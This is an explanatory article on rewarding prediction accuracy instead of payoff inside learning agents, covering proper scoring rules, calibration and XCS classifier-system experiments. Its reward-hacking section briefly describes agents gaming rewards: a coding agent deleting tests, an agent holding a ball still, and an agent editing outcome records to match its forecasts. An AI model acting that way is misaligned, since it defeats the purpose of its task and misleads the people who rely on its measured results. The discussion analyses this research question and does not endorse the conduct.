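# Rewarding accurate prediction instead of high reward inside learning agents

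## Two ways of giving credit inside a learning agent

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment and learns from what follows. After an action, the agent may receive a reward, a number that represents how well things went. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the agent's goal as learning a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This expected sum, an average over the possible outcomes of chance, is called the expected return. For a chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the expected return is the probability of winning.

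A learning agent might make forty moves to win a game and receive a single number as its reward. Some of those moves won the game, many made no difference, and one or two may have been blunders that the opponent missed. Working out which decisions to strengthen is the credit assignment problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that late and noisy rewards make it hard to tell a lucky outcome from the result of an informed decision.

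The same problem arises among the agent's internal parts. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the general case, in which a learner has to improve a strategy made of interacting pieces, using feedback about how well the task is going. A component is any internal part of an agent that training can credit separately, such as a rule, a module, a stated confidence, or a world model (a learned part that predicts what the environment will do after an action). Credit is whatever makes a component survive, grow or count for more in later decisions.

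Training usually gives components payoff-based credit, which rises with the reward a component obtains or expects. Accuracy-based credit rises as a component's prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what happened, gets smaller. A component that predicts correctly earns full credit whether the outcome is good or bad.

Demski argues that accuracy is easier to learn from than reward. After a wrong prediction, the observed outcome shows which way to correct it. After a disappointing action, the agent knows what that action earned but not what the alternatives would have earned. Many agents therefore contain a "critic", which learns to predict future reward, and an "actor", which learns from the critic's predictions. Demski first suspected that learning to act always requires such a predictor. A reader objected in the comments that REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts actions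 directly from rewards, works without one, and Demski largely accepted the objection. REINFORCE does learn more noisily as a result. The argument therefore supports the view that prediction helps an agent assign credit, but doesn't show that an agent needs it to learn.

### Choosing an action and choosing a component

An agent has to pick actions, and its training has to pick components. These are separate choices, and they can run on separate measures.

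A delivery agent can take one of two roads, and half the days are wet. The mountain road earns 100 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. The valley road always earns 40. The agent starts with two rules. "Take the mountain road in any weather" predicts a reward of 50, the road's average, and "on wet days take the valley road" predicts 40.

Suppose payoff settles both choices. The mountain rule has the higher average payoff, so the agent picks it over the valley rule even on wet days, when the mountain rule earns nothing. The agent averages 50 a day. The mountain rule is overgeneral, meaning that it applies in some situations where it is right and others where it is wrong, and its high payoff on good days offsets the bad days in its average.

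If accuracy decides which rules survive, the mountain rule loses its credit, because it predicts 50 and is off by 50 every day. If the search for new rules finds the two narrower versions, "mountain road when dry, expect 100" and "mountain road when wet, expect 0", both survive because both are correct. The agent still picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it takes the mountain road on dry days and the valley road on wet ones, and averages 70.

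The oldest rule-learning systems did not make this separation. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces the development of these systems, which evolve populations of if-then rules. The standard design that John Holland described in 1980 gave each rule a single number, called strength, and used it to select both actions and the parents of new rules. XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, uses predicted reward to select actions and the accuracy of that prediction to select parents.

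The delivery example also shows a drawback of rewarding accuracy. The rule "mountain road when wet, expect 0" keeps its place in memory as securely as the rule that earns 100. It is worth keeping here because it records what to avoid. But an agent could fill its memory with correct predictions about actions that nobody would ever want it to take, because accuracy doesn't measure whether a prediction is worth knowing.

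### Three places where accuracy can enter

One way to use accuracy in training is to make survival depend on it, as in the delivery example. Components compete, and the inaccurate ones disappear or stop producing offspring.

Training can also keep every component and weight each one by its accuracy when they make a joint decision. Suppose two modules predict the reward of the same action, one at 80 and the other at 20. If their past errors give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the joint prediction is 74. If the weights are reversed, it is 26. An agent whose best alternative is worth 50 would take the action in the first case but not in the second, even though the modules' own predictions are the same in both.

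Alternatively, the developer can reward the whole policy for accuracy. The agent receives a prediction reward for correctly forecasting an outcome, such as the next state of its environment or its own success. This can be in addition to the task reward (the signal for doing the task well) or instead of it. Calibration rewards, which a language model receives for accurately stating how sure it is, are an example of this approach.

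Results differ between these uses of accuracy, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another. When accuracy determines which predictors survive or how much weight they get, the agent can still choose actions for task reward, and accuracy only affects which predictions it relies on. A reward for accurate prediction shapes everything the policy does, including its actions. If those actions affect what is being forecast, the agent can raise its score by making the world easier to predict. For example, an agent rewarded only for forecasting a ball's position does best by holding the ball still.

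The division is not exact, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts even if the component that produced it takes no action. For example, a published forecast of a bank run may start the run. Researchers call this performative prediction. Once an agent acts on its components' forecasts, selecting components only for accuracy may keep one whose forecasts come true because the agent acted on them.

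### Scoring a forecast

Prediction error is easy to compute for a component that predicts a single number, such as a reward of 40, but harder for one that predicts probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good.

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before machine learning did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to forecast something other than what they thought would happen, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score meant to remove that incentive. For yes-or-no events, the modern version is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are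 better. Brier's original formula added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

Consider a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and is wondering whether to report 0.7 or a more impressive 0.9.

- Reporting 0.7 costs (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
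- Reporting 0.9 costs 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it does not. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Exaggerating adds 0.04 to the average penalty. In general, for a belief p and a report r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. In the standard definition, given in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking scores are not even proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of its square, the same forecaster receives an average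 penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0. A learner trained on that penalty would learn to report certainty whenever it thought an event more likely than not.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the chance of rain stays at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reports. This assumption is safe for weather but less safe for an agent that forecasts the results of its own actions.

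Comparing scores across components also takes care. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores for competing forecasters are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations, because some situations are easier to predict. A forecaster in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred can say "1%" every day and average a score of about 0.01, while nobody predicting fair coin tosses can average better than 0.25 in the long run. Likewise, a rule inside an agent that applies only in easy cases would look better than one that predicts hard cases skillfully. Meteorologists correct for this by measuring each forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery note that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

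### Calibrated and uninformative

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence turn out true. Calibration is useful because anyone can take the probabilities at face value, without knowing the forecaster's habits. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who says 0.4 when it rains 20% of the time and 0.6 when it rains 80% of the time. Someone who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above still makes the right choice, because each forecast falls on the same side of 0.5 as the true frequency. But someone who takes one at 0.3 or above carries it on all the 0.4 days, when the true chance of rain is only 20%.

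A calibrated forecaster can still tell people almost nothing. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows this with the example of a place where it rains only on odd days. The table gives three ways of forecasting the weather there, scored over an even number of days.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
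| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was among days with the same forecast. The two add up to the Brier score. Lower is better for all three.

The forecaster who repeats 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for planning a picnic. The one who alternates between 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but far more helpful, because they saw the pattern and only understated it. Relabelling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0% would make these forecasts perfect. Relabelling can't fix the constant 50%, because it gives wet and dry days the same forecast. Foster and Hart proved that a simple procedure can relabel forecasts as they come in, by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had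 the same forecast. Over time, this removes the error due to miscalibration and keeps the forecaster's skill.

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomised procedure can achieve calibration in the long run for any sequence of outcomes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Calibeating Made Simple* that calibration alone cannot separate real expertise from uninformative procedures. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasts also be as sharp as possible, meaning as concentrated on particular outcomes as calibration allows.

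The same difference applies to an agent that reports its confidence. Suppose a language model answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches "70% sure" to every answer. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.21, but its user cannot tell which answers to check. Training that rewarded calibration alone would already give this model the maximum reward. Training on the Brier score would still favour a model that gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

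### Reward hacking, and what accuracy might change

Reward hacking means getting high measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. For example, a coding agent may be rewarded when tests pass, but passing tests only approximates the real aim of a correct fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting the tests as a known way to collect the reward without doing the work.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise by distinguishing the true reward from the proxy used in training. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. When the agent may adopt any randomised policy, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives the same return whatever the agent does, but useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent can choose from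 only a limited set of policies.

A policy trained on a prediction reward can hack it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, and both have counterparts here. Some agents exploit a flaw in what is rewarded, as the agent with the ball does when it holds the ball still. Others exploit gaps in the environment, as an agent would if it could edit the record of outcomes to match its forecasts. Accuracy-based credit for components is a different case, because the policy as a whole need not be trained to raise any component's accuracy.

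The case for crediting accuracy therefore depends on three questions. The first is about honesty, and asks whether this kind of credit leads an agent to report what its internal state supports, including when nobody will later check and score the answer. The second is whether it reduces reward hacking or moves the cheating from the task to the prediction score. The third is about judging internal parts, and asks whether low prediction error is a better guide than a record of high reward to which components an agent should rely on when it acts.

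## Rule populations selected for accuracy: the XCS experiments

A learning classifier system learns a population of if-then rules by trial and error. Each rule has a condition, which describes the situations where it applies, and an action to take in them. The designer encodes every situation as a string of bits, and a condition is a string of the same length made from the symbols 0, 1 and #. The # means "don't care" and matches either bit. The condition 1#1 matches the inputs 111 and 101, and ### matches every three-bit input. A rule is more general when its condition has more # symbols.

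Trying every possible rule is practical only in tiny problems. Six-bit inputs and two actions allow 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 rules, but 24-bit inputs and eight actions allow more than two trillion. These systems therefore search for rules with a genetic algorithm. It picks two parent rules, copies them, swaps parts of the copies and changes a few symbols at random. The offspring then replace other rules in the population. A rule's chance of becoming a parent depends on its fitness, the number that represents credit in these systems.

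Genetic algorithms usually look for a single best solution. A classifier system needs a set of different rules that solve the task together, as Bull points out in *Learning Classifier Systems*. This makes it harder to choose a fitness measure, because rules for different situations compete for the same limited memory.

### From predicted reward to strength

John Holland and Judith Reitman built the first working classifier system, CS-1, in 1978. Each rule had a prediction of the reward that typically followed its use, and this prediction also served as the rule's fitness. When a reward arrived, CS-1 checked the predictions of all the rules used since the previous reward. It maintained or raised those that were no higher than the actual reward and sharply cut those that were higher.

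A rule that always earns 500 has the same average payoff as one that earns 1000 or 0 at random. In CS-1, the first rule's prediction can stay at 500, but the second takes a heavy penalty whenever it predicts a reward and gets nothing, so it tends to end up with lower fitness.

In CS-1, a rule's fitness was the reward it predicted, so a rule that correctly predicted a reward of 0 would have had a fitness of 0. Bull's description of fitness in CS-1 as essentially based on how accurately a rule predicts reward is therefore only partly right. CS-1 is better described as using payoff-based credit with a penalty for overestimates.

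CS-1 learned a maze with seven locations and two actions, which helped it learn a larger maze faster than an untrained copy did. However, its genetic algorithm tended to fill the population with a single general rule. Holland and Reitman avoided this by breeding the rules for each action separately. That worked for their mazes, where the best solution was one rule for going left and one for going right, but it would not have worked for a task that needed many rules.

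Holland's 1980 redesign dropped the check on overestimates. Rules bid for the right to act, and each bid was a small fraction of the rule's strength, adjusted for how specific its condition was. The winner's bid was subtracted from its strength and added to the strength of the rules that had acted just before it, while the rule that acted last received the reward from the environment. Holland called this scheme the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass water to a fire, because it passed reward back to earlier rules that had helped bring about a later success.

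Under the bucket brigade, a rule did well if it led to reward on average, so an inconsistent rule could have the same strength as a consistent one with the same average reward. Bull judges that, with hindsight, this was perhaps the most significant difference between the two systems.

Some later designers made consistency a factor in fitness again. In 1989 Lashon Booker recorded how much each rule's rewards varied, and sometimes raised the fitness of the consistent rules. Peter Frey and David Slate, working on letter recognition in 1991, had trouble balancing the taxes and bids in a strength-based system, so they switched to breeding rules by how often their bids were correct. Bull reports that performance stayed about the same but good settings became easier to find.

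### Wilson's objections to payoff

Stewart Wilson's 1995 paper, *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*, introduced XCS and argued that payoff is a poor measure of fitness. One problem is that payoffs differ between niches, which are groups of situations that call for roughly the same rules. If one niche has a payoff of 1000 and another has at most 100, rules for the first will out-reproduce rules for the second. The agent then has no rules to guide it in situations where 100 is the highest possible payoff.

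The usual remedy was to divide each reward among the rules that had acted together. Ten rules that share a reward of 1000 get 100 each, so rules stop accumulating in a crowded niche. But a rule's strength then no longer shows what its action will earn, because the strength also depends on how many other rules share the reward.

Tasks with several steps create a similar imbalance. Designers usually discount later rewards, so a rule that acts ten steps before the goal has much lower strength than one that acts at the end. The earlier rule may still be the best one for its situation, and the agent may never reach the goal without it.

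Breeding rules only within their own niche removes some of this unfair competition, but selection by payoff still favours rules for the action that earns most there, so rules for the other actions die out. The system then loses its estimates of what those actions would earn, which matters if the rewards change.

Overgeneral rules are the most direct problem. If a genetic algorithm selects rules only by average payoff, it treats an accurate rule with a moderate reward the same as an overgeneral rule with the same average. Selection therefore doesn't stop generalisation when a rule becomes unreliable.

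Wilson's solution was to base fitness only on accuracy, so that an accurate rule has as good a chance of surviving in a low-reward niche as in a high-reward one.

### One trial in XCS

The multiplexer, a standard test problem for classifier systems, shows how this works. In the six-bit version, the first two bits are the address of one of the four data bits that follow, and the right answer is the value of that data bit. For the input 100110, the address is 10, binary for two, and the data bits are 0110. Addresses start at zero, so address two is the third data bit, and the right answer is 1.

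Suppose a right answer earns 1000 and a wrong one earns 0. XCS first collects the rules whose conditions match the input, which form the match set. Partway through learning, the match set might look like this:

| Condition | Action | Predicted reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10##1# | 1 | 1000 | 0.95 |
| 1##### | 1 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 10##1# | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| #####0 | 0 | 625 | 0.03 |

The first and third rules are always correct about the reward. The second and fourth are overgeneral, so their predictions are only averages.

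XCS then predicts the reward for each action by averaging the rules' predictions, weighted by fitness. The prediction for action 1 is 0.95 × 1000 + 0.05 × 500 = 975, and the prediction for action 0 is 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 625, or about 19. With equal weights the predictions would be 750 and 312.5, so weighting by fitness brings both much closer to the true rewards of 1000 and 0.

Next, XCS chooses an action. On each trial, it usually has an equal chance of exploring, by acting at random, and exploiting, by taking the action with the highest predicted reward. The rules in the match set that recommend the chosen action form the action set, and XCS updates only these rules based on the result.

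For each rule in the action set, XCS keeps a prediction p, an error e and a fitness F. Bull gives the updates in five steps, where R is the reward and β is a learning rate, commonly set to 0.2.

1. The error moves towards the size of the latest mistake: e becomes e + β(|R − p| − e).
2. The prediction moves towards the reward: p becomes p + β(R − p).
3. XCS converts the error into an accuracy between 0 and 1.
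4. It divides each rule's accuracy by the total for the action set, which gives the rule's relative accuracy.
5. The fitness moves towards the relative accuracy by the same fraction β.

Suppose XCS chooses action 1 and receives a reward of 1000. The accurate rule's prediction doesn't change. The overgeneral rule's prediction rises from 500 to 600, and its error stays at 500. If its next reward is 0, its prediction drops to 480 and its error rises to 520. Further experience will not make this rule accurate, because no single prediction is right for all the situations it covers.

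XCS sets a new rule's fitness to the average of its relative accuracies for the first 1/β updates (five, if β is 0.2). This stops an arbitrary starting value from distorting the fitness for long.

The genetic algorithm runs from time to time inside the current niche and picks two parents according to fitness. Wilson used the match set as the niche in 1995 and switched to the action set in 1998, which reduced crossbreeding between rules that need to generalise in different ways. Deletion works across the whole population and is more likely to remove rules from crowded niches. If no rule matches an input, XCS creates one by copying the input, replacing some of its bits with # and adding a random action.

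Relative accuracy makes rules in the same niche compete for a fixed amount of credit. If an action set contains only poor rules, the least inaccurate one still receives most of the credit, so the search can make progress before it finds an accurate rule.

In tasks with several steps, the system updates its rules before the final reward arrives. It estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus a discounted version of the highest reward it currently predicts for the next step. This method comes from Q-learning, a standard way of learning the values of actions. A rule's error is therefore measured partly against the system's own predictions for the next step, so a good rule can look inaccurate while the rules that act after it are still being learned.

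### Turning error into accuracy

Wilson's 1995 accuracy function has a threshold, e₀, which sets how much error the system tolerates. A rule with an error at or below the threshold has an accuracy of 1. Above the threshold, its accuracy is

accuracy = exp[ln(α) × (e − e₀)/e₀]

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the same as raising α to the power (e − e₀)/e₀. At twice the threshold the accuracy equals α, and each further increase of e₀ in the error multiplies it by α again.

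With a threshold of 10 and an α of 0.1, the rule that always earns 500 learns to predict 500, so its error goes to 0 and its accuracy is 1. The guesser also predicts about 500, but it is off by about 500 each time. The exponent is (500 − 10)/10 = 49, so its accuracy is 0.1⁴⁹, or 10⁻⁴⁹. A strength-based system could not distinguish the two rules, because both predict about 500.

Wilson tried three versions of this function. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, published the first version and recorded his reasons for replacing it. It was a simple step, which gave every rule above the threshold the same low accuracy. The 1995 exponential came next, and by mid-1998 Wilson had replaced it with a power function, α(e/e₀)^−ν, where the exponent ν is typically 5. With a threshold of 10 and an α of 0.1 throughout, they give the following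 accuracies:

| Error | Step function | Exponential (1995) | Power function (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The step function separates accurate rules from inaccurate ones, but it gives the same score to an error of 20 and an error of 500. The genetic algorithm therefore gets little guidance on how to improve an inaccurate rule. The exponential function fixes this by raising a rule's score with each reduction in error.

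The power function came from work on tasks with several steps. Early in a long sequence, discounting makes predicted rewards very small, so the errors are small too. With the exponential, the ratio between two rules' accuracies depends on the absolute difference between their errors. Raising the error from 20 to 40 divides the accuracy by 100, while raising it from 200 to 400 divides it by 10²⁰. Wilson wanted doubling the error to reduce accuracy by the same factor at any scale. With the power function and an exponent of 5, that factor is always 32, provided both errors are above the threshold.

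The steepness of the fall-off can decide whether the system learns at all. Kovacs and colleagues tested this in UCS, a relative of XCS for tasks where the system is told the right answer. In UCS, a rule's accuracy is the fraction of inputs it classifies correctly, and its fitness is that fraction raised to a power. On the 11-bit multiplexer, the system ended no better than it started with an exponent of 5, but reached 100% accuracy on the training examples with exponents of 10 or more.

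A rule that always gives the same answer is right about half the time on this problem. It would have half the fitness of a perfect rule with an exponent of 1, but only about a thousandth with an exponent of 10. Selection can therefore be too weak to remove such rules when fitness is proportional to accuracy, especially if they greatly outnumber accurate rules.

Fitness based on accuracy is still in use. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes XCSF, a version of XCS that learns mathematical functions. XCSF also calculates each rule's fitness by comparing its average error with a threshold, and weights the rules' predictions by fitness. The purpose of the whole system is accuracy, so there is no choice to make between accuracy and payoff.

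### Why accurate rules also become general

Accuracy alone does not favour general rules. The six-bit multiplexer has 64 inputs and two actions, so 128 fully specific rules, one for each pair of input and action, would all be perfectly accurate. But 16 general rules can cover the same pairs with the same accuracy. Each one fixes the two address bits and the data bit they select, and has # in the other three positions.

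XCS favors general rules because of where rules reproduce and where they can be deleted, without an explicit bonus for generality. The rule "10##1#, action 1" applies to eight inputs, while "100110, action 1" applies to only one. When both are in the same niche and equally accurate, they have equal fitness, but the general rule has about eight times as many chances to reproduce because it applies more often. Deletion covers the whole population, so copies of the general rule gradually replace the specific one. Wilson called this the generalization hypothesis.

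The process stops when more generality would reduce accuracy. Suppose mutation turns one more bit of the general rule into #, which gives "1###1#, action 1". This rule is right on 75% of its inputs, so it predicts about 750, and its average error is about 375. With Wilson's 1995 settings, its accuracy is less than 10⁻³⁶. It has twice as many chances to reproduce as the general rule, but its fitness is so low that it almost never does.

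Bull describes how Martin Butz and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in 2004. Their measure is specificity, the fraction of symbols in a condition that are not #. If the population's average specificity is s, the average specificity in an action set is approximately

s / (2 − s)

In random conditions, each position holds a 0 or 1 with probability s and a # with probability 1 − s. A 0 or 1 matches a random input bit half the time, while a # always matches. Among the rules that match, the share of specific symbols (0s and 1s) is (s/2) / (s/2 + 1 − s) = s/(2 − s). If half the symbols in the population are specific, only a third of the symbols in an average action set are. Parents come from the action set, so their offspring tend to be more general than the population as a whole.

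Mutation works against this drift, because changing symbols at random pushes specificity towards two thirds. Butz and colleagues combined the two forces in an equation that predicts how specificity changes over time. With a mutation rate of 4% and no selection for accuracy, the forces balance at a specificity of about 8%, which means about 92% of the population's symbols are #. Selection for accuracy has to be strong enough to stop the drift at the right point, which is another reason for the steep accuracy function.

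The argument also shows how the process can fail at the start. The first rules have to be general enough to cover all the inputs, or the system will keep deleting rules to make room for new ones. But if they are too general, they may all be about equally inaccurate, so differences in accuracy can't guide the search. Butz later showed that if the designer accounts for these limits, XCS can learn a restricted class of logical problems in polynomial time with high probability. That supports the generalization hypothesis for those problems, but it doesn't guarantee that XCS finds the most compact set of rules in every environment. Tim Kovacs's optimality hypothesis, proposed in 1997, is that XCS has the potential to evolve a complete, accurate and maximally general description of its problem.

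### Keeping rules that predict failure

Of the 16 general rules for the six-bit multiplexer, eight give the right answer and eight give the wrong one. The rule "10##1#, action 0, expect 0" gives the wrong answer, but it always predicts its reward exactly, so its accuracy is 1. Its fitness can be as high as that of the rule that earns a reward of 1000.

Like the delivery agent's rule about the mountain road on wet days, these rules record what to avoid. A system that keeps only successful rules cannot distinguish a bad action from one it has never tried. Bull reports that keeping a full map of actions and rewards also gave XCS an advantage over an earlier system on some changing tasks.

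The disadvantage of keeping rules for wrong answers is that they use memory and learning time. UCS keeps only the rules for correct answers, and it learned faster than an equivalent XCS on several benchmark tasks. The extra memory and time grow with the number of actions. If an agent has eight possible actions and only one is right in each situation, seven eighths of the combinations of situation and action that XCS is designed to map are failures.

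### The 1995 experiments

Wilson first tested XCS on the six-bit multiplexer, replacing the usual reward of 1000 or 0 with 16 payoff levels, one for each combination of the address, the value of the data bit it selects, and a right or wrong answer. This made accurate prediction harder, because rules for different situations had to learn different values. It also tested whether rules for low-paying situations would survive.

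Wilson ran the experiment 10 times with a population of 400 rules. XCS reached full performance after about 2,000 exploration trials, and its error in predicting rewards fell close to zero. The low error matters as much as the performance for accuracy-based fitness, because a system can choose the right action with poor predictions as long as it ranks the actions correctly. XCS had learned to predict the rewards for both the right and the wrong action.

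The six-bit problem has only 128 combinations of input and action, too few to show much practical benefit from this method. An agent that acted at random and recorded each reward in a table would see all of them after about 700 trials on average, and the table would need less memory than 400 rules. The experiment does show that the mechanism works, because the evolved rules generalised across inputs while still predicting different rewards correctly.

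The 11-bit multiplexer offers more scope for generalisation. Three address bits now point to one of eight data bits, so there are 2,048 inputs and 4,096 combinations of input and action. Only 32 general rules, each covering 128 inputs, are needed to cover every combination. In Wilson's experiments, XCS learned this problem too, in roughly 10,000 exploration trials. An agent filling in a table by trying combinations at random would need about 36,000 trials on average to see them all. Here XCS did better than memorisation because a single trial could improve the prediction for many inputs.

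Both multiplexers give an immediate reward that never varies for a given input and action, so an accurate rule always exists and XCS only has to find it. If rewards were random, even the best possible rule could have a large error, and XCS would have trouble telling it from an overgeneral one.

Wilson's third test, Woods2, required the system to take several steps to earn a reward. Woods2 is a grid containing blocks of rocks and food, and it wraps around at the edges. The agent can move in eight directions and sees the eight cells around it. Each cell is described by three bits, so the input has 24 bits. The two kinds of rock look different from each other, as do the two kinds of food, but both kinds of each work the same way, so a good general rule should ignore these differences. Each trial starts in an empty cell and ends when the agent reaches food, which earns a reward of 1000.

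The shortest route to food from a random empty cell averages about 1.7 steps. XCS learned to find food in close to that many steps and evolved rules that ignored many of the input bits. This showed that accuracy-based fitness could work when most actions earn no immediate reward and the system has to learn from its own predictions about the next step.

Woods2 is still an easy test of this ability, because food is never more than two steps away. Wilson used a discount factor of 0.71, so a move is worth 1000 if it reaches food, 710 if it leaves the agent one step away, and 504 if it is wasted and leaves the agent two steps away. An error threshold of 10 easily separates values this far apart.

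Longer routes would make the error threshold a problem. Thirteen steps from food, the best move is worth about 16 and a wasted step about 12. A rule that covered both moves could predict 14 and be wrong by only 2. With a threshold of 10, XCS would treat that rule as perfectly accurate, even though the agent needs to tell the two moves apart to find its way. The 1998 power function does not solve this, because it still gives full accuracy to every rule with an error below the threshold. A lower threshold would separate the two moves, but it would also make XCS less tolerant of small errors everywhere else.

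## Accuracy against payoff: direct comparisons and failures

In XCS, Wilson based fitness on accuracy instead of payoff, but he also bred rules within niches and took the reward update from Q-learning, so the success of XCS doesn't show which change was responsible. In *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000), Tim Kovacs pointed out that nobody had yet compared the two kinds of fitness in detail. He later studied SB-XCS, a payoff-based version of XCS in which a rule's fitness is the reward it predicts.

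### Strong overgeneral rules

Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often and can go left or right in each.

| Situation | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 200 |

The rule "in A, go left" correctly predicts 1000, and "in B, go right" correctly predicts 200. The overgeneral rule "always go left" predicts 500, the average of 1000 in A and 0 in B. In B, this prediction is higher than the correct rule's 200, so the agent goes left and earns nothing. Breeding makes the problem worse because the overgeneral rule has two and a half times the fitness of the correct rule for B and applies twice as often, so its copies can push the correct rule out of the population.

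Kovacs calls such a rule a strong overgeneral, meaning that it is wrong in some situations but stronger than a correct rule it competes with there. XCS would reject it because its prediction is always off by 500, while "in B, go right, expect 200" is never wrong.

Kovacs (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, worked out the minimal conditions for these rules and traced them to the reward function. In the two-situation case the condition is simple. Let H be the reward for the right action in the better-paid situation, L the reward for the right action in the worse-paid one, and W the reward for the wrong action there. The overgeneral rule averages (H + W)/2, which is more than L when

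H − L > L − W

A strong overgeneral can exist only if the difference between the two correct rewards is larger than the reward lost by a mistake in the lower-reward situation. In the table, 800 is more than 200, so the overgeneral rule wins. If going right in B earned 600, the comparison would be 400 against 600 and the correct rule would win. If both correct actions earned the same reward, the difference would be zero and a strong overgeneral could not exist. The outcome also depends on how often each situation occurs. With the rewards in the table, "always go left" beats the correct rule whenever A makes up more than a fifth of the cases.

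Kovacs describes a reward function as biased when correct actions earn different amounts in different situations. The designer of a one-step task can remove the bias by paying the same for every right answer, but this removes any information about which mistakes matter most. In a multi-step task, discounting creates the bias even if there is only one reward. With Wilson's discount factor of 0.71 and food worth 1000, the last move before the food is worth 1000. Ten steps from the food, the best move is worth 46 and a wasted move is worth 33. A rule that recommended both the last move and the wasted one would average about 516, eleven times the strength of the correct rule for the distant position.

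Kovacs (2004) concluded in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* that all but trivial sequential tasks have highly biased values. Strong overgenerals had high fitness in SB-XCS but not in XCS, and Kovacs blamed them for the poor learning and generalisation of payoff-based systems on fairly simple tasks. The analysis used an extremely simplified classifier system and didn't measure how much these rules reduce performance in practice.

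### Noise reverses the result

The same work showed how to design tasks with the opposite outcome, where XCS favours an overgeneral rule and SB-XCS doesn't. In these tasks, rewards vary more in some situations than in others.

For example, suppose that in situation C going right earns 0 or 1200 with equal probability, an average of 600, while going left always earns 575. In situation D, going right always earns 500. The precise rule "in C, go right" predicts 600 and is off by 600 every time. The rule "in C or D, go right" predicts 550 if the two situations are equally common. It is off by an average of 600 in C and by 50 in D, so its average error is 325.

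XCS therefore rates the vaguer rule as more accurate. With the 1998 accuracy function and an exponent of 5, the vaguer rule's accuracy is about 21 times that of the precise rule. If the vaguer rule takes over in C, XCS predicts 550 for going right and mistakenly chooses the steady 575 instead. Selecting rules by payoff would have favoured the precise rule, by 600 to 550.

Some prediction error comes from a badly drawn rule, which evolution can fix, and some comes from chance in the environment, which no rule can remove. Pier Luca Lanzi proposed that each rule estimate how much uncertainty the environment causes, so that XCS can exclude that uncertainty when evaluating the rule. This helps only as far as XCS can use experience to tell the two sources of error apart.

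### Payoff works better when rules share it

Strong overgenerals are a problem for payoff-based credit when every rule receives the full reward. ZCS, a simplified payoff-based system that Wilson published a year before XCS, instead divides each reward equally among the rules that recommended the chosen action.

Suppose the population has 50 copies of "in A, go left" sharing 1000, and 10 copies of "in B, go right" sharing 200. Every copy gets 20. The copy counts tend to settle near this balance, because rules with larger shares reproduce more until their shares shrink. Now add one copy of "always go left". It gets about 20 in A and nothing in B, so it averages 10, half of what the correct rules get, and tends to die out. To choose an action, ZCS adds up the strengths of the rules that recommend each one, which restores the original values of 1000 and 200.

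*ZCS Redux* (Larry Bull and Jacob Hurst, 2002) uses simple equations to show that ZCS can perform optimally on both one-step and multi-step tasks with suitable settings, and confirms this in maze experiments. The case against payoff is therefore narrower than Kovacs's example alone suggests. Payoff-based credit can produce good rules as long as something stops overgeneral rules from surviving on the high payoffs they receive in their best situations.

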